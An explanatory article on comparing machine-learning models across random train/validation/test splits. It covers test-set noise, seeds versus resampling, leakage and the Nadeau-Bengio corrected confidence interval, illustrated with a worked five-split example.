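# Comparing machine-learning models on random train/validation/test splits: confidence intervals, significance tests and learning curves

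## What a test score from random splits measures

Supervised machine learning builds predictors from labelled examples. The examples might be photographs of blood cells, each labelled with whether the cell carries a malaria parasite, and the predictor is then used to label new photographs. A flexible predictor can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and score the predictor on those.

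This is straightforward with plenty of data, but many researchers have little. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half of them hold fewer than 1,000 examples. If a researcher splits such a small dataset only once, chance strongly affects the score. A common remedy is to split it at random several times, train each model from scratch on every split, and average the scores. Many papers then claim that one model beats another based on three to ten scores per model. Research on the statistics of such claims dates back to the 1990s, but practitioners have been slow to adopt it. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recalls reviewing five papers for a leading conference, of which one compared its models satisfactorily.

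### Training, validation and test parts

A *random split* is a random division of a dataset into three parts. The training part is for fitting the model's parameters. The validation part is for making choices, such as which architecture to use or when to stop training. The test part stays unused until every choice is final, and then yields one score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns that examples used to decide when training stops are development data, whatever a paper calls them.

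A *trial* is one complete run of training, selection on the validation part and a single scoring on the test part. It produces a *trained model*, a predictor that no longer changes. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices: the initial weights of a neural network, the order of the training examples, and sometimes the split itself.

A different split gives a different score because it changes both the model and the examples used to test it. The effect can be drastic when the test part is tiny. The same guide describes a test part of 18 cases on which one split gives 17 correct answers (94.4%) and another gives 14 (77.8%). The higher-scoring test part may contain only one positive case. If so, the score is very weak evidence that the model can find positives at all. The guide therefore recommends reporting absolute counts alongside the usual percentages.

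### Trained models and learning procedures

A test score of 86% from one trial is evidence about the model trained in that trial. It is also evidence, though weaker, about the *learning procedure*, which is everything that turns data into a trained model, including tuning and early stopping.

Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) illustrates the difference with two products. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells builds one classifier into it and wants to know how accurate that classifier is. A company selling an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail is choosing a learning algorithm, which will later produce a different classifier for each user. Someone who proposes a new machine-learning method is nearly always evaluating an algorithm, as the email company is.

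Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, distinguish the *risk* of a trained model, which is its average error on new examples from the same source, from the *expected risk*, which is the average of that risk over all possible training sets of a given size from that source. Random splits mainly address the expected risk. The mean score from five splits estimates how well the procedure does on average, rather than how well any one of the five trained models does. Eve and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased for any number of splits, and that tuning counts as part of the procedure, provided it never uses the test part.

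The estimate applies only to the training size used, however. If each split uses 800 of 1,000 examples for training, the mean score estimates how well the procedure performs with 800 training examples. A researcher who then refits the model on all 1,000 gets a new model that is probably slightly better but untested.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the true error of the model fitted to the whole dataset, once the inputs are fixed. Ordinary least squares is the standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship. The model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. By a classical result, the coefficients and residuals are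 independent for given inputs. The estimate is therefore no higher when the fitted model is bad than when it is good, and it tracks the average error over training sets. The result also applies to estimates from data splitting.

Outside least squares the separation is less clear. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the risk and the expected risk are so close for many methods that the distinction hardly affects an interval, though the gap can be substantial for random forests with many input variables. In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the average over splits can help even in estimating a single model's error. On bicycle-hire data, with a large training part and a small test part, the mean over 41 random splits was a much better guide to one particular model's error than that model's own test score, which was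 too noisy because the test part was small. With a small training part and a large test part, the model's own score tended to be the better guide.

Dietterich arranged the questions a researcher might be asking into a list of nine. Eight of them concern a single domain, that is, one kind of task and data:

| Question | Enough data for a separate test set | Little data, so examples do double duty |
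|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | 1 | 2 |
| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | 3 | 4 |
| How accurate are the classifiers an algorithm produces? | 5 | 6 |
| Which of two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | 7 | 8 |

Question 9 is which of two algorithms does better across many domains. Williams reduces the list to three comparisons: predictors on one task, learning algorithms on one task, and learning algorithms across tasks. Dietterich focused on Question 8 because many research datasets were too small for Question 7. Comparing two models by random splits of one modest dataset falls under Question 8, and answering it requires assuming that what holds at the reduced training size also holds at the full size.

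### Five splits, two models

In a hypothetical case, a researcher has 1,000 labelled examples and wants to compare a new model, A, with a baseline, B. She makes five random splits, each with 800 training, 100 validation and 100 test examples, and runs both models on the same five splits. Each score is the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly.

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
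|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86 | 80 | 87 | 78 | 84 | 83.0 | 15 |
| Baseline B | 81 | 80 | 83 | 77 | 82 | 80.6 | 5.3 |
| A minus B | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The variance is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their mean, divided by four, which is one fewer than the number of scores. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures how much scores vary from one trial to the next. It is 3.9 points for A, 2.3 for B and 2.1 for the differences.

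A's and B's scores rise and fall together across splits, so the differences between them vary less than either row of scores. Real experiments show the same pattern. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) compares several methods on five splits. The best method's scores ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%, the methods' scores tended to rise and fall together, and no method came first on every split. The leading methods' scores varied between splits by about as much as their means differed.

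### Why the scores move

Dietterich named four sources of variation. The test set may happen to suit one model. The training set may too, since some methods produce a very different classifier when a few examples are removed. The training program also makes random choices, which the seed fixes. Finally, some labels may be wrong, which limits how low any method's error rate can go.

In an experiment with random splits, the first two sources come from the same examples. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, note that each example affects the average score through its own test when it is held out and through the models it helps to train when it is not. They divide the variance of the average into *sampling variance*, due to which examples the researcher collected, and *split noise*, due to how chance divided them. More random splits reduce the split noise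 but not the sampling variance. After five splits, much of both remains. Each of the 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of missing any one test part, so about 590 of them (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59) are never in a test part, while about 80 are in two or more.

The noise from the choice of test examples is the easiest to calculate, using the *standard error*, which is the estimated uncertainty of a mean or of a difference between means. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation describes how much people differ. Dividing it by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 5, which estimates how far the mean of these 36 people may lie from the mean of the whole population.

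An accuracy is a mean too, the mean of a row of ones (right) and zeros (wrong). If a trained model is right with probability p, the standard deviation of a single answer is √(p(1 − p)), and the standard error of its accuracy on n independent test examples is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

This is the binomial standard error. For a model at 83% accuracy on 100 test examples, it is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. If the same unchanged model were tested on many new sets of 100 examples, it would score between about 79% and 87% on roughly two-thirds of them. Four times as many test examples would halve the standard error to 1.9 points. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the same formula for sets of 125 or more examples and notes that it works well as long as the accuracy is not close to 0 or 100%.

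In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of randomness change real scores. Using about eight years of graphics-processor time, they varied one source at a time on five tasks, from image classification to protein binding, with 200 seeds for each source within training. Resampling the data changed the scores most. The variance from initial weights was generally less than half as large, and the choice of tuning settings contributed about as much as the initial weights. On the three classification tasks where they checked the binomial formula, it came close to the spread they observed from resampling, so most of that spread was noise from the finite test set.

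In recent work on language models, sometimes test-set noise is larger and sometimes the variation between training runs is. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a decision model for European languages, gives a margin of about 2.5 points (two standard errors) for an accuracy near 86% on 764 test items, while retraining on identical data moved two results by no more than 0.5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when only the seed changed and the benchmark stayed fixed, training variation was roughly twice as large as the noise from sampling test questions. These results are compatible because test-set noise shrinks as the test set grows, while the variation between training runs does not. Which is larger therefore depends on the size of the test set and how stable the training is. With 100 test examples, as in the invented case, training variation is unlikely to exceed test-set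 noise.

Model A's standard deviation of 3.9 points is close to the binomial value of 3.8. Baseline B's is 2.3, below the 4.0 that the formula gives at 80.6%. Five scores are too few to show that B is the steadier model, because a standard deviation calculated from five normally distributed scores falls between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one in 95% of experiments. The ratio of observed to binomial standard deviation is 1.03 for A and 0.58 for B, both within that range. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) reports 32 combinations of language model, benchmark and numerical precision, each scored on five splits of 100 items. The observed standard deviation fell below the binomial value in 24 of the 32, and chance is enough to explain most of these shortfalls.

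### What a significance test asks

By Habibzadeh's rule, the standard error of A's mean would be 3.9 divided by the square root of 5, or 1.7 points. But the rule requires independent scores, and scores from splits that share examples are not independent. Whatever the correct standard error is, a lead of 2.4 points has to be compared with noise of similar size, and a significance test is a formal way to do that.

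A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference. Dietterich's version, which suits comparisons of learning procedures, is that two algorithms trained on random training sets of a fixed size have the same error rate on a randomly drawn test example. This hypothesis is about the procedures, so it can be true even when two particular trained models differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference. The *false positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. It should be 5% if researchers decide in advance to declare a difference whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. *Power* is how often the test detects a true difference of a given size. A test with 30% power to detect a two-point advantage would miss that advantage in seven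 experiments out of ten.

People often misread p-values. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors in every group, including statistics teachers. A common error is to read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Wasserstein and Lazar reject this interpretation in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance. They add that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. A small p-value therefore does not show that a gain of 2.4 points is important.

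Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) argue in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation, along with the null hypothesis. This matters for random splits because a test may treat five overlapping splits as five independent experiments. A small p-value may then mean that the models differ or only that the splits overlap, and the researcher can't tell which from the p-value alone. Different tests make different assumptions, so they can return different p-values for the same scores.

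Model A scored higher on four of the five splits and tied on the other, with an average lead of 2.4 points. Is A the better learning procedure at this training size?

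## Planning the splits and runs

The result of comparing models depends partly on choices that the researcher makes before training and that a significance test doesn't check. She chooses which examples and seeds change between trials, how large the training, validation and test sets are, and which data each model can learn from before it is tested.

### Four designs

Someone who can afford several trials per model usually picks one of four designs.

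- *One fixed split with several seeds.* The researcher divides the data once, then retrains each model with new initial weights and a new data order. The training and test examples stay the same.
- *Repeated random splits.* She draws new training, validation and test parts for every trial. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo cross-validation.
- *K-fold cross-validation.* She divides the dataset into K equal parts and runs K trials, holding out a different part for testing each time. Every example serves as a test example exactly once.
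- *Repeated K-fold.* She reshuffles the dataset and goes through K-fold cross-validation again, as often as she can afford.

The table below applies them to model A, which is 83% accurate on 1,000 examples. The last column gives the standard error from the choice of test examples alone, under the cautious assumption that models from different trials get the same examples wrong.

| Design | Test part | What changes between trials | Standard error of A's mean (points) |
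|---|---|---|---|
| One split, 5 seeds | 100 | Initial weights, data order | 3.8 |
| 5 random splits | 100 | Also the training and test examples | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | 200 | The same, with every example tested once | 1.2 |
| 5-fold, repeated 4 times | 200 | The same, with every example tested four times | 1.2 |

On that assumption, five seeds on one split are no better than one seed. Five random splits add new test examples but still leave more than half of the dataset untested. Five-fold cross-validation tests all 1,000 examples and lowers the standard error to 1.2 points, the binomial standard error for that many examples. Repeating the cross-validation does not lower it further, because there are no new examples to test.

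K-fold cross-validation ties the number of trials to the size of the test part. Five trials require test parts of 200 examples, and test parts of 100 require ten trials. With random splits, the researcher can choose the two separately and add trials one at a time. The corrected resampled t-test, a paired test that accounts for data shared between trials, was also designed for random splits.

### What more seeds cannot remove

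Eve and colleagues divide the test-set noise in a score into two components. One is common to every run on a given split, and comes from which examples happen to be in the test part. The other is specific to one fit, and comes from which of those examples that particular run gets wrong. For the average of K runs on a fixed split,

variance = common component + (fit-specific component) / K.

More seeds shrink only the last term. For a method with no randomness, that term is zero because every seed gives the same score.

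An experiment on simulated data with 100 training examples compared 20 seeds on a fixed split with 20 random splits. For a small neural network, the 20 seeds reduced the noise as much as a test set 2.1 times as large would have, and the 20 random splits reduced it as much as one 6.7 times as large. For ridge regression, a linear method with no randomness, the figures were 1.0 (no reduction) and 3.9.

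With a fixed split, repeated runs also estimate one model's lead over another on a particular test set rather than in general. If the 100 test examples happen to suit model A, fifty seeds will give a very precise estimate of A's lead on those examples, and the narrow interval around it will look reassuring. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that adding runs does not shrink the gap between the lead on one test set and the lead in general, and that the spread between runs does not reveal this gap. They point out that people often want to know the lead on a particular test set, for example when a benchmark has an official one. That lead is rarely what a researcher with one modest dataset and no official test set wants to know.

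Varying only the initial weights was nevertheless the usual practice when Bouthillier and colleagues examined it in 2021. When they measured each source of variation separately, resampling the data mattered most, and the order of the training examples mattered about as much as the initial weights. They then measured how precise an average of up to 100 runs was when some sources stayed fixed, and compared it with a compute-intensive procedure that repeats everything, including tuning, for every run. Averaging many runs that varied only the initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs of the full procedure. Varying only the data split gave the precision of two to ten full runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning gave the precision of two to 100 full runs.

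This is because runs that share a split or a set of tuning choices are correlated, and averaging cannot remove the luck they share. Varying everything except the tuning also took less time, with 100 such runs taking 21 hours, against 1,070 hours for the full procedure. The models are old (one was BERT, a language model from 2018), and the data resampling drew examples with replacement, which differs slightly from random splitting. The more recent comparison by Eve and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

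### How much more splits help

The usual expectation is that extra splits soon stop paying. If two scores from different splits have correlation ρ, and a single score has variance σ², the mean of K scores has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K).

As K grows, the term containing K shrinks toward zero and the variance approaches its floor, σ²ρ. Nadeau and Bengio suggested in 2003 that ρ is roughly the test fraction, the share of the dataset in each test part. With a test fraction of 20%, five splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its floor, which gives some support to the habit of stopping at five.

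Eve and colleagues checked the expectation directly. This requires far more labelled data than a small benchmark has, so they drew small *study sets* from large datasets and treated each one as if it were all the data available. They split each study set repeatedly, with 20% for testing. They also kept back a *benchmarking set* of between 60,000 and 600,000 examples, large enough to measure any trained model's true performance almost exactly. Subtracting a model's benchmarking score from its test score gives the error due to the small test part. They averaged this error over K splits, repeated the process with fresh study sets, and calculated how much the average varied.

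For comparison, they tested models from a single split on larger and larger test sets. The *sample gain* of K splits is how many times larger a single test set must be to match the precision of the K-split average. With a gain of 5, the average is as precise as a result from a single test set five times as large.

| Data and method | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
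| Simulated: average of 200 randomised trees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Simulated: small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated: linear model on random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Lymph-node images: three image networks | 4.6–5.3 | 7.6–11.1 | not run |
| Yelp reviews: three language models | 2.9–3.7 | 6.1–11.1 | not run |

In every row, the gain was still rising at five splits. The real-data figures are rough because they are based on 50 repetitions. The highest, 11.1, has a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.7. One image network even appears to gain 5.3 from five splits, which is probably estimation noise.

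A gain of 14.8 is possible even though the whole study set was only five times the size of one test part, because unstable methods make different mistakes on the same example when their training data change. Testing an example again with a new model therefore averages out some of the noise from individual fits. Ridge regression makes nearly the same mistakes every time, so retesting adds little and its gain levels off near 5, the size of the study set relative to one test part. In either case, more splits cannot make up for an unrepresentative dataset.

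The sample gain also excludes real differences in quality between the trained models, because each model's own benchmarking score is subtracted. A researcher comparing learning procedures has to account for those differences too.

Using more splits sometimes matters a great deal. On the Yelp reviews with 3,000 training examples, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn and scored so badly that its average was slightly lower than BERT's. A single split gave the correct order of the averages in 24% of repetitions, and 20 splits gave it in 56%. A bigger test set did not help, because the rare failures only appear when the model is retrained.

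Eve and colleagues also tried repeated five-fold cross-validation on the lymph-node images. After five trials, its gains were 3.9 to 6.3 for the three image networks, compared with 3.2 to 4.4 for random splits. After 20 trials, the two designs were too close to separate. K-fold therefore mostly helps people who can run very few trials.

### Deciding when to stop

Nobody with a small dataset has a benchmarking set, so Eve and colleagues offer a statistic that needs only the splits already run. They call it the *redundancy*. For each pair of splits, take the examples that are in both test parts and note the loss of each split's model on each example (for accuracy, 0 if right and 1 if wrong). Calculate the correlation between the two models' losses, pool it over all pairs, and multiply by the test fraction. Writing ω for the result, the gain from K splits is approximately

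K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

A high redundancy means that the models keep failing on the same examples, so further splits will add little. The redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain after 20 across 663 simulated set-ups, and −0.90 on the lymph-node images. Those figures average over many repetitions, but a researcher gets only one reading. In a separate check on single readings, no run in the highest third for redundancy reached a gain of 10 or more after 20 splits, while only about a third of the runs in the lowest third reached even a gain of 7. Redundancy is therefore a better guide to when to stop than to whether continuing will help. It can be used only with a score that is an average over examples, which rules out the area under the ROC curve.

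In the invented case the test fraction is 10%, so the redundancy cannot exceed 0.1. Even at that maximum, the formula gives a gain of 3.6 for five splits, 6.9 for 20 and 9.6 for 200. Going from five splits to 20 is therefore worthwhile whatever the redundancy, and the statistic is useful only for deciding whether to go beyond 20. It would be unreliable after three splits anyway, because two test parts of 100 examples share only about ten, and a model with 83% accuracy gets just one or two of those wrong.

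### Same splits, separate tuning

Both models should run on identical splits. In the invented case, the differences between A and B have a variance of 4.3. If the researcher had given each model its own random splits, the variance of a difference would have been about 15 + 5.3 = 20.3, nearly five times as large, because a hard test set would no longer lower both scores together. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend sharing the seeds as well. Sharing the seed for initial weights has little benefit when the architectures differ, but it does no harm.

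Researchers should tune each model afresh on every split, using only that split's training and validation parts. Tuning once and reusing the settings takes less compute, but later test parts will then contain examples that helped to choose those settings. Repeated tuning may also make extra splits more valuable. In the simulations by Eve and colleagues, tuning the small neural network by grid search raised its gain at 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, because the search chose different settings on different splits. Grid search made little difference for the randomised trees. The models being compared also need the same tuning budget, or the comparison will partly measure how much each was tuned.

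### Keeping test data out of training

*Leakage* is any route by which information from the test examples reaches the model, or the choices behind it, before the test. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 public two-class tabular datasets, half of them with fewer than about 1,900 rows. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct cross-validation and a version with one deliberate mistake on the same folds, then measured the change in AUC. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

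| Mistake | Mean rise in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | 2,047 |
| Replacing categories with label averages from all the data | 0.021 | 1,208 |
| Choosing the best of 10 configurations by test score | 0.040 | 2,047 |
| Selecting features on all the data, few features | 0.001 | 72 |
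| Selecting features on all the data, more than one per ten examples | 0.018 | 49 |

Textbooks warn most often about fitting the scaler before splitting the data, which turned out to be nearly harmless. It is still better to fit it on the training part alone. This takes one line of code, and the same line prevents more serious leakage from steps such as feature selection and anything that uses labels.

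The 0.040 rise from choosing among configurations is partly a real improvement, because Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random. Roth attributes about 90% of the rise to noise at the typical dataset size, though that share depends on a strong assumption about how large the noise is. On datasets of 10,000 rows or more, most of the rise was real. For someone with 1,000 examples, choosing a configuration by test score is still one of the most damaging mistakes on the list.

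Duplicates across the split can also inflate test scores. When copies of 10% of the test examples were in the training data, flexible models gained roughly 0.013 to 0.026 in AUC. The same problem arises when classes are balanced before splitting by copying examples of the rarer class, because copies of one example end up on both sides of the split. This raised the AUC by 0.079 on average with 1,000 examples and by 0.247 with 50. Balancing should be done after the split, and only on the training data.

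### Related examples and rare classes

Random splitting assumes that the examples are unrelated. If a dataset holds ten images from each patient, a random split puts some of a patient's images in the training set and others in the test set, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting by group prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. If the model must predict the future, the test examples should come later than the training examples. The researcher can still run several trials by moving the cut-off date forward.

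The evidence on the size of these effects is thin. Roth found only one suitable grouped dataset, on predicting advertisement clicks, where random splitting raised the AUC by about 0.01. Public datasets seldom keep the patient or customer IDs that a better study would need. For time order, Roth found 14 datasets with genuine dates. Random splitting raised the AUC by 0.023 on average across these datasets, but it raised the AUC in only 57% of them. The largest rise, 0.12, was on a 20,000-row subsample of a credit-card fraud dataset, where patterns change as criminals adapt. On the full dataset, the rise was only 0.013.

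The case for splitting by group or time therefore depends less on these averages than on what the score is meant to measure. A hospital that will use a model on new patients needs to test it on patients whose data were not used to develop it. A hundred images from ten patients also provide less evidence than a hundred images from a hundred patients, so the binomial formula gives too small a standard error for grouped data.

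*Stratifying* means keeping the share of each class the same in every part. It matters most when a class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 examples are positive, an unstratified test part of 100 will usually contain one to nine of them, and any measure of how well the model finds positives will vary with that number. Eve and colleagues saw almost no effect on their three image networks, whose two classes were equally common. Stratifying did halve the variance of single-split accuracy for a fourth network, which had barely learned anything and often gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its accuracy followed the class shares of the test part. They recommend stratifying for every classification task because it takes no extra effort and did no detectable harm in their experiments.

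### How large to make the test part

Every example used for testing leaves one fewer for training. With 200 test examples per split instead of 100, the standard error of model A's mean over five splits would fall from 2.0 points to about 1.6, under the same cautious assumption as before. If the validation part stayed at 100, the training part would shrink from 800 to 700. Both models would probably score a little lower, and the mean would estimate performance with 700 training examples.

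A small drop in performance that is equal for both models would hardly affect the comparison. But if one model benefits more from extra data, the better model at 700 training examples may not be the better one at 800. Eve and colleagues found that rankings on their real datasets could depend on the training size. More splits reduce the noise without changing the training size, so a researcher who can run many splits should keep the training part close to the size she cares about. If she can run only a few, a larger test part makes more sense.

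Enlarging the test set stops making the comparison more precise once the variation between training runs dominates. After that, only more runs help, as Knopov and Shvai show.

The validation part uses examples that could otherwise go to training or testing. Accuracy on 100 validation examples is as noisy as accuracy on 100 test examples, so she will sometimes pick a slightly worse setting. She could instead drop the fixed validation part and tune by cross-validation within the 900 examples outside the test part, which takes more computing.

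### A protocol for the invented case

With 1,000 examples and two models, the researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the score, the direction of the comparison, and the number of splits or the rule for adding more. (The number can be calculated from the smallest difference worth detecting.)
2. Remove duplicates, and check whether examples share a patient, a source or an order in time. If they do, split by group or by date.
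3. Draw five stratified random splits of 800, 100 and 100 examples, and save the lists so that both models use the same ones.
4. On each split, fit all preprocessing on the 800 training examples, and tune A and B with equal budgets on the training and validation parts.
5. Use a new seed for each split, and the same seed for both models.
6. Score each final model once on the test part. Save which examples it got right as well as the percentage, and keep the score of any run that failed to learn.
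7. If there is computing time left, run both models on more splits, up to about 20. Decide this without looking at which model is ahead.

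## Reporting a mean with a confidence interval

A paper could report model A's five scores as "83.0 ± 3.9". Depending on the paper, the figure after the ± may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and each implies a different precision for the mean.

### What the ± can mean

In this case 3.9 is the standard deviation. It is useful to someone who will train the model once and wants to know how far a single score may fall from 83%. Adding splits does not shrink the standard deviation, but it does reduce the uncertainty of the mean, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval.

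In a result reported only as "83.0 ± 3.9, five splits", 3.9 could be the standard deviation, the standard error or the 95% interval itself. The ordinary 95% interval would be ±4.8 if 3.9 is the standard deviation and ±10.8 if it is the standard error.

The ordinary calculation is

mean ± t × s / √K,

where s is the standard deviation of the K scores and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. For model A this gives 2.776 × 3.87 / √5 = 4.8, so the interval runs from 78.2% to 87.8%.

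The multiplier allows for s being only a rough estimate. If the researcher knew the true standard deviation, she could use 1.96, the value for a normal distribution. With five scores (four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scores) the multiplier is 2.78, and with three scores it is 4.30. Using 1.96 for model A gives ±3.4, which is too narrow. Even if the scores were independent and normally distributed, an interval calculated this way would contain the true value only 88% of the time with five scores, and 81% with three.

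If she had stopped after three splits, her scores would have been 86, 80 and 87, with a mean of 84.3 and an interval of ±9.4, from 74.9% to 93.7%. The standard deviation of those three scores is 3.8, almost the same as for all five, so nearly all the extra width comes from having fewer scores.

### Why the ordinary interval is too narrow

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a learning procedure, repeating the experiment means collecting 1,000 new examples and splitting them. We cannot tell from the five scores how much the result would change with new examples, because all five come from the same 1,000. If those examples happen to be easy, all five scores will tend to be too high, and we cannot detect this from their spread.

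The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of a single score over repeated experiments, and let τ be the covariance between the scores of two splits of the same dataset, which measures how far they are high or low together. The variance of a sum of K scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ² / K + ((K − 1) / K) τ.

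As K grows, the first term disappears and the second approaches τ, which is the floor that extra splits cannot lower.

The ordinary interval instead estimates the variance of the mean as s²/K. This omits the covariance term, and s² also tends to underestimate σ², because chance variation shared by all the scores doesn't make them differ from one another. On average, s² equals σ² − τ. Subtracting (σ² − τ)/K from the formula above leaves τ, so the ordinary calculation understates the variance of the mean by τ on average, however many splits she runs.

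Random splits of a fixed dataset are independent draws, so the ordinary interval of ±4.8 is reasonable for the average she would get from endless splits of her own 1,000 examples. But readers of a paper usually want to know how the procedure would do on other data from the same source, which this interval doesn't measure.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

To widen the interval by the right amount, she needs τ, or equivalently the correlation ρ = τ/σ². Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 assumption, that this correlation equals the test fraction, can be written as

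ρ = n_test / (n_test + n_train).

Their correction follows in three steps.

1. The variance of the mean can be rewritten as σ²(1 − ρ) × (1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)).
2. The observed variance s² estimates σ²(1 − ρ), so it can take the place of that part.
3. With the assumed correlation, ρ/(1 − ρ) simplifies to n_test/n_train.

The corrected standard error is therefore

s × √(1/K + n_test / n_train).

In the invented case, K is 5 and the test part has 100 examples. The assumed correlation is the test part's share of the whole dataset, so the 100 validation examples count as training data and n_train is 900. The factor becomes 1/5 + 100/900 = 0.311 instead of the ordinary 0.2. The standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.2 points, and the interval widens from ±4.8 to ±6.0 points, so it now runs from 77.0% to 89.0%. Counting only the 800 examples used to fit the model's parameters would give ±6.1, so whether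 the validation examples are included hardly matters here.

The correction matters more as the number of splits grows. The table below shows the interval each method would give if A's standard deviation stayed at 3.9. The coverage figures assume normally distributed scores with a correlation of exactly 0.1.

| Splits | Ordinary 95% interval | Its actual coverage | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
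| 5 | ±4.8 | 91% | ±6.0 |
| 10 | ±2.8 | 85% | ±4.0 |
| 25 | ±1.6 | 70% | ±3.1 |
| 100 | ±0.8 | 43% | ±2.7 |

Adding splits narrows the ordinary interval but lowers its coverage. With unlimited splits its width would shrink to zero, while the corrected interval would level off at about ±2.5 points.

### Is the assumed correlation right?

The assumption would hold exactly if every trained model got the same examples wrong. A score would then depend only on which 100 examples were in the test part. Two random test parts share ten examples on average, a tenth of each, so their scores would have a correlation of 0.1.

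*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves a central limit theorem whose variance for the mean over random splits implies the same correlation for large datasets, equal to the test fraction. The theorem mainly requires that the trained models converge to some fixed predictor, at any rate, as the data grow. It concerns the average true accuracy of the models the researcher actually trained, so it leaves out differences in quality between training sets.

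Fava's result also suggests a second interval, for researchers who have saved which test examples each model got right. The binomial formula then gives the noise in a single answer, so they don't have to estimate a standard deviation from five scores. A's standard error is 2.0 points and the multiplier is 1.96, which makes the interval ±3.9. By coincidence, the standard deviation is also 3.9, so "83.0 ± 3.9" could correctly report either. But the narrower interval covers only the average accuracy of the five trained models, not the expected accuracy of the learning procedure.

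For real models, the correlation can be higher or lower than Nadeau and Bengio assumed. Unstable models make different mistakes on the same example, which lowers it. Eve and colleagues measured gains over 200 splits of simulated data, with a test fraction of 20%. Those gains imply a correlation in the test-set noise of about 0.20 for ridge regression, which matches the assumption, but only about 0.06 for the linear model on random features.

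Overlap between training sets has the opposite effect. Two random sets of 900 examples from the same 1,000 share about 810, so the models trained on them tend to be similarly good or bad. If some training sets produce better models than others, this raises the correlation between scores and makes the corrected interval too narrow. You can't tell from five scores which effect is larger.

### Why the data cannot settle it

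Estimating the correlation would be better than assuming it, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance in K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data.

The main argument needs only the fold scores. Each score has true mean μ and variance σ², and any two have covariance τ. The square of a score is σ² + μ² on average, and the product of two different scores is τ + μ² on average. The variance of the mean of the K scores is σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K. Combining the squares and products with the same weights gives this variance plus an unwanted μ², because the weights add up to one. Subtracting the square of the observed mean does not solve the problem, because that square exceeds μ² on average by the variance being estimated. The squares and products give only two equations for the three unknowns μ, σ² and τ. The full proof uses the losses on individual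 examples, which adds another covariance but leaves the same μ².

The same problem arises with random splits. As Eve and colleagues note, Nadeau and Bengio showed that no estimator built from the individual test losses and their squares and products is unbiased in general.

These results rule out a formula that is right on average for all data, but a formula could still be approximately right under reasonable assumptions, or be conservative. Two methods avoid the problem by running extra experiments within the dataset.

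*Conservative-Z*, also from Nadeau and Bengio, divides the dataset into two halves and averages the results of random splits within each half. The halves share no examples, so the two averages are independent, and half of their squared difference estimates the variance of such an average. Repeating this with other ways of halving the data and taking the mean gives the final estimate. The method is called conservative because it overestimates the variance for the full dataset, since each average used only half the examples.

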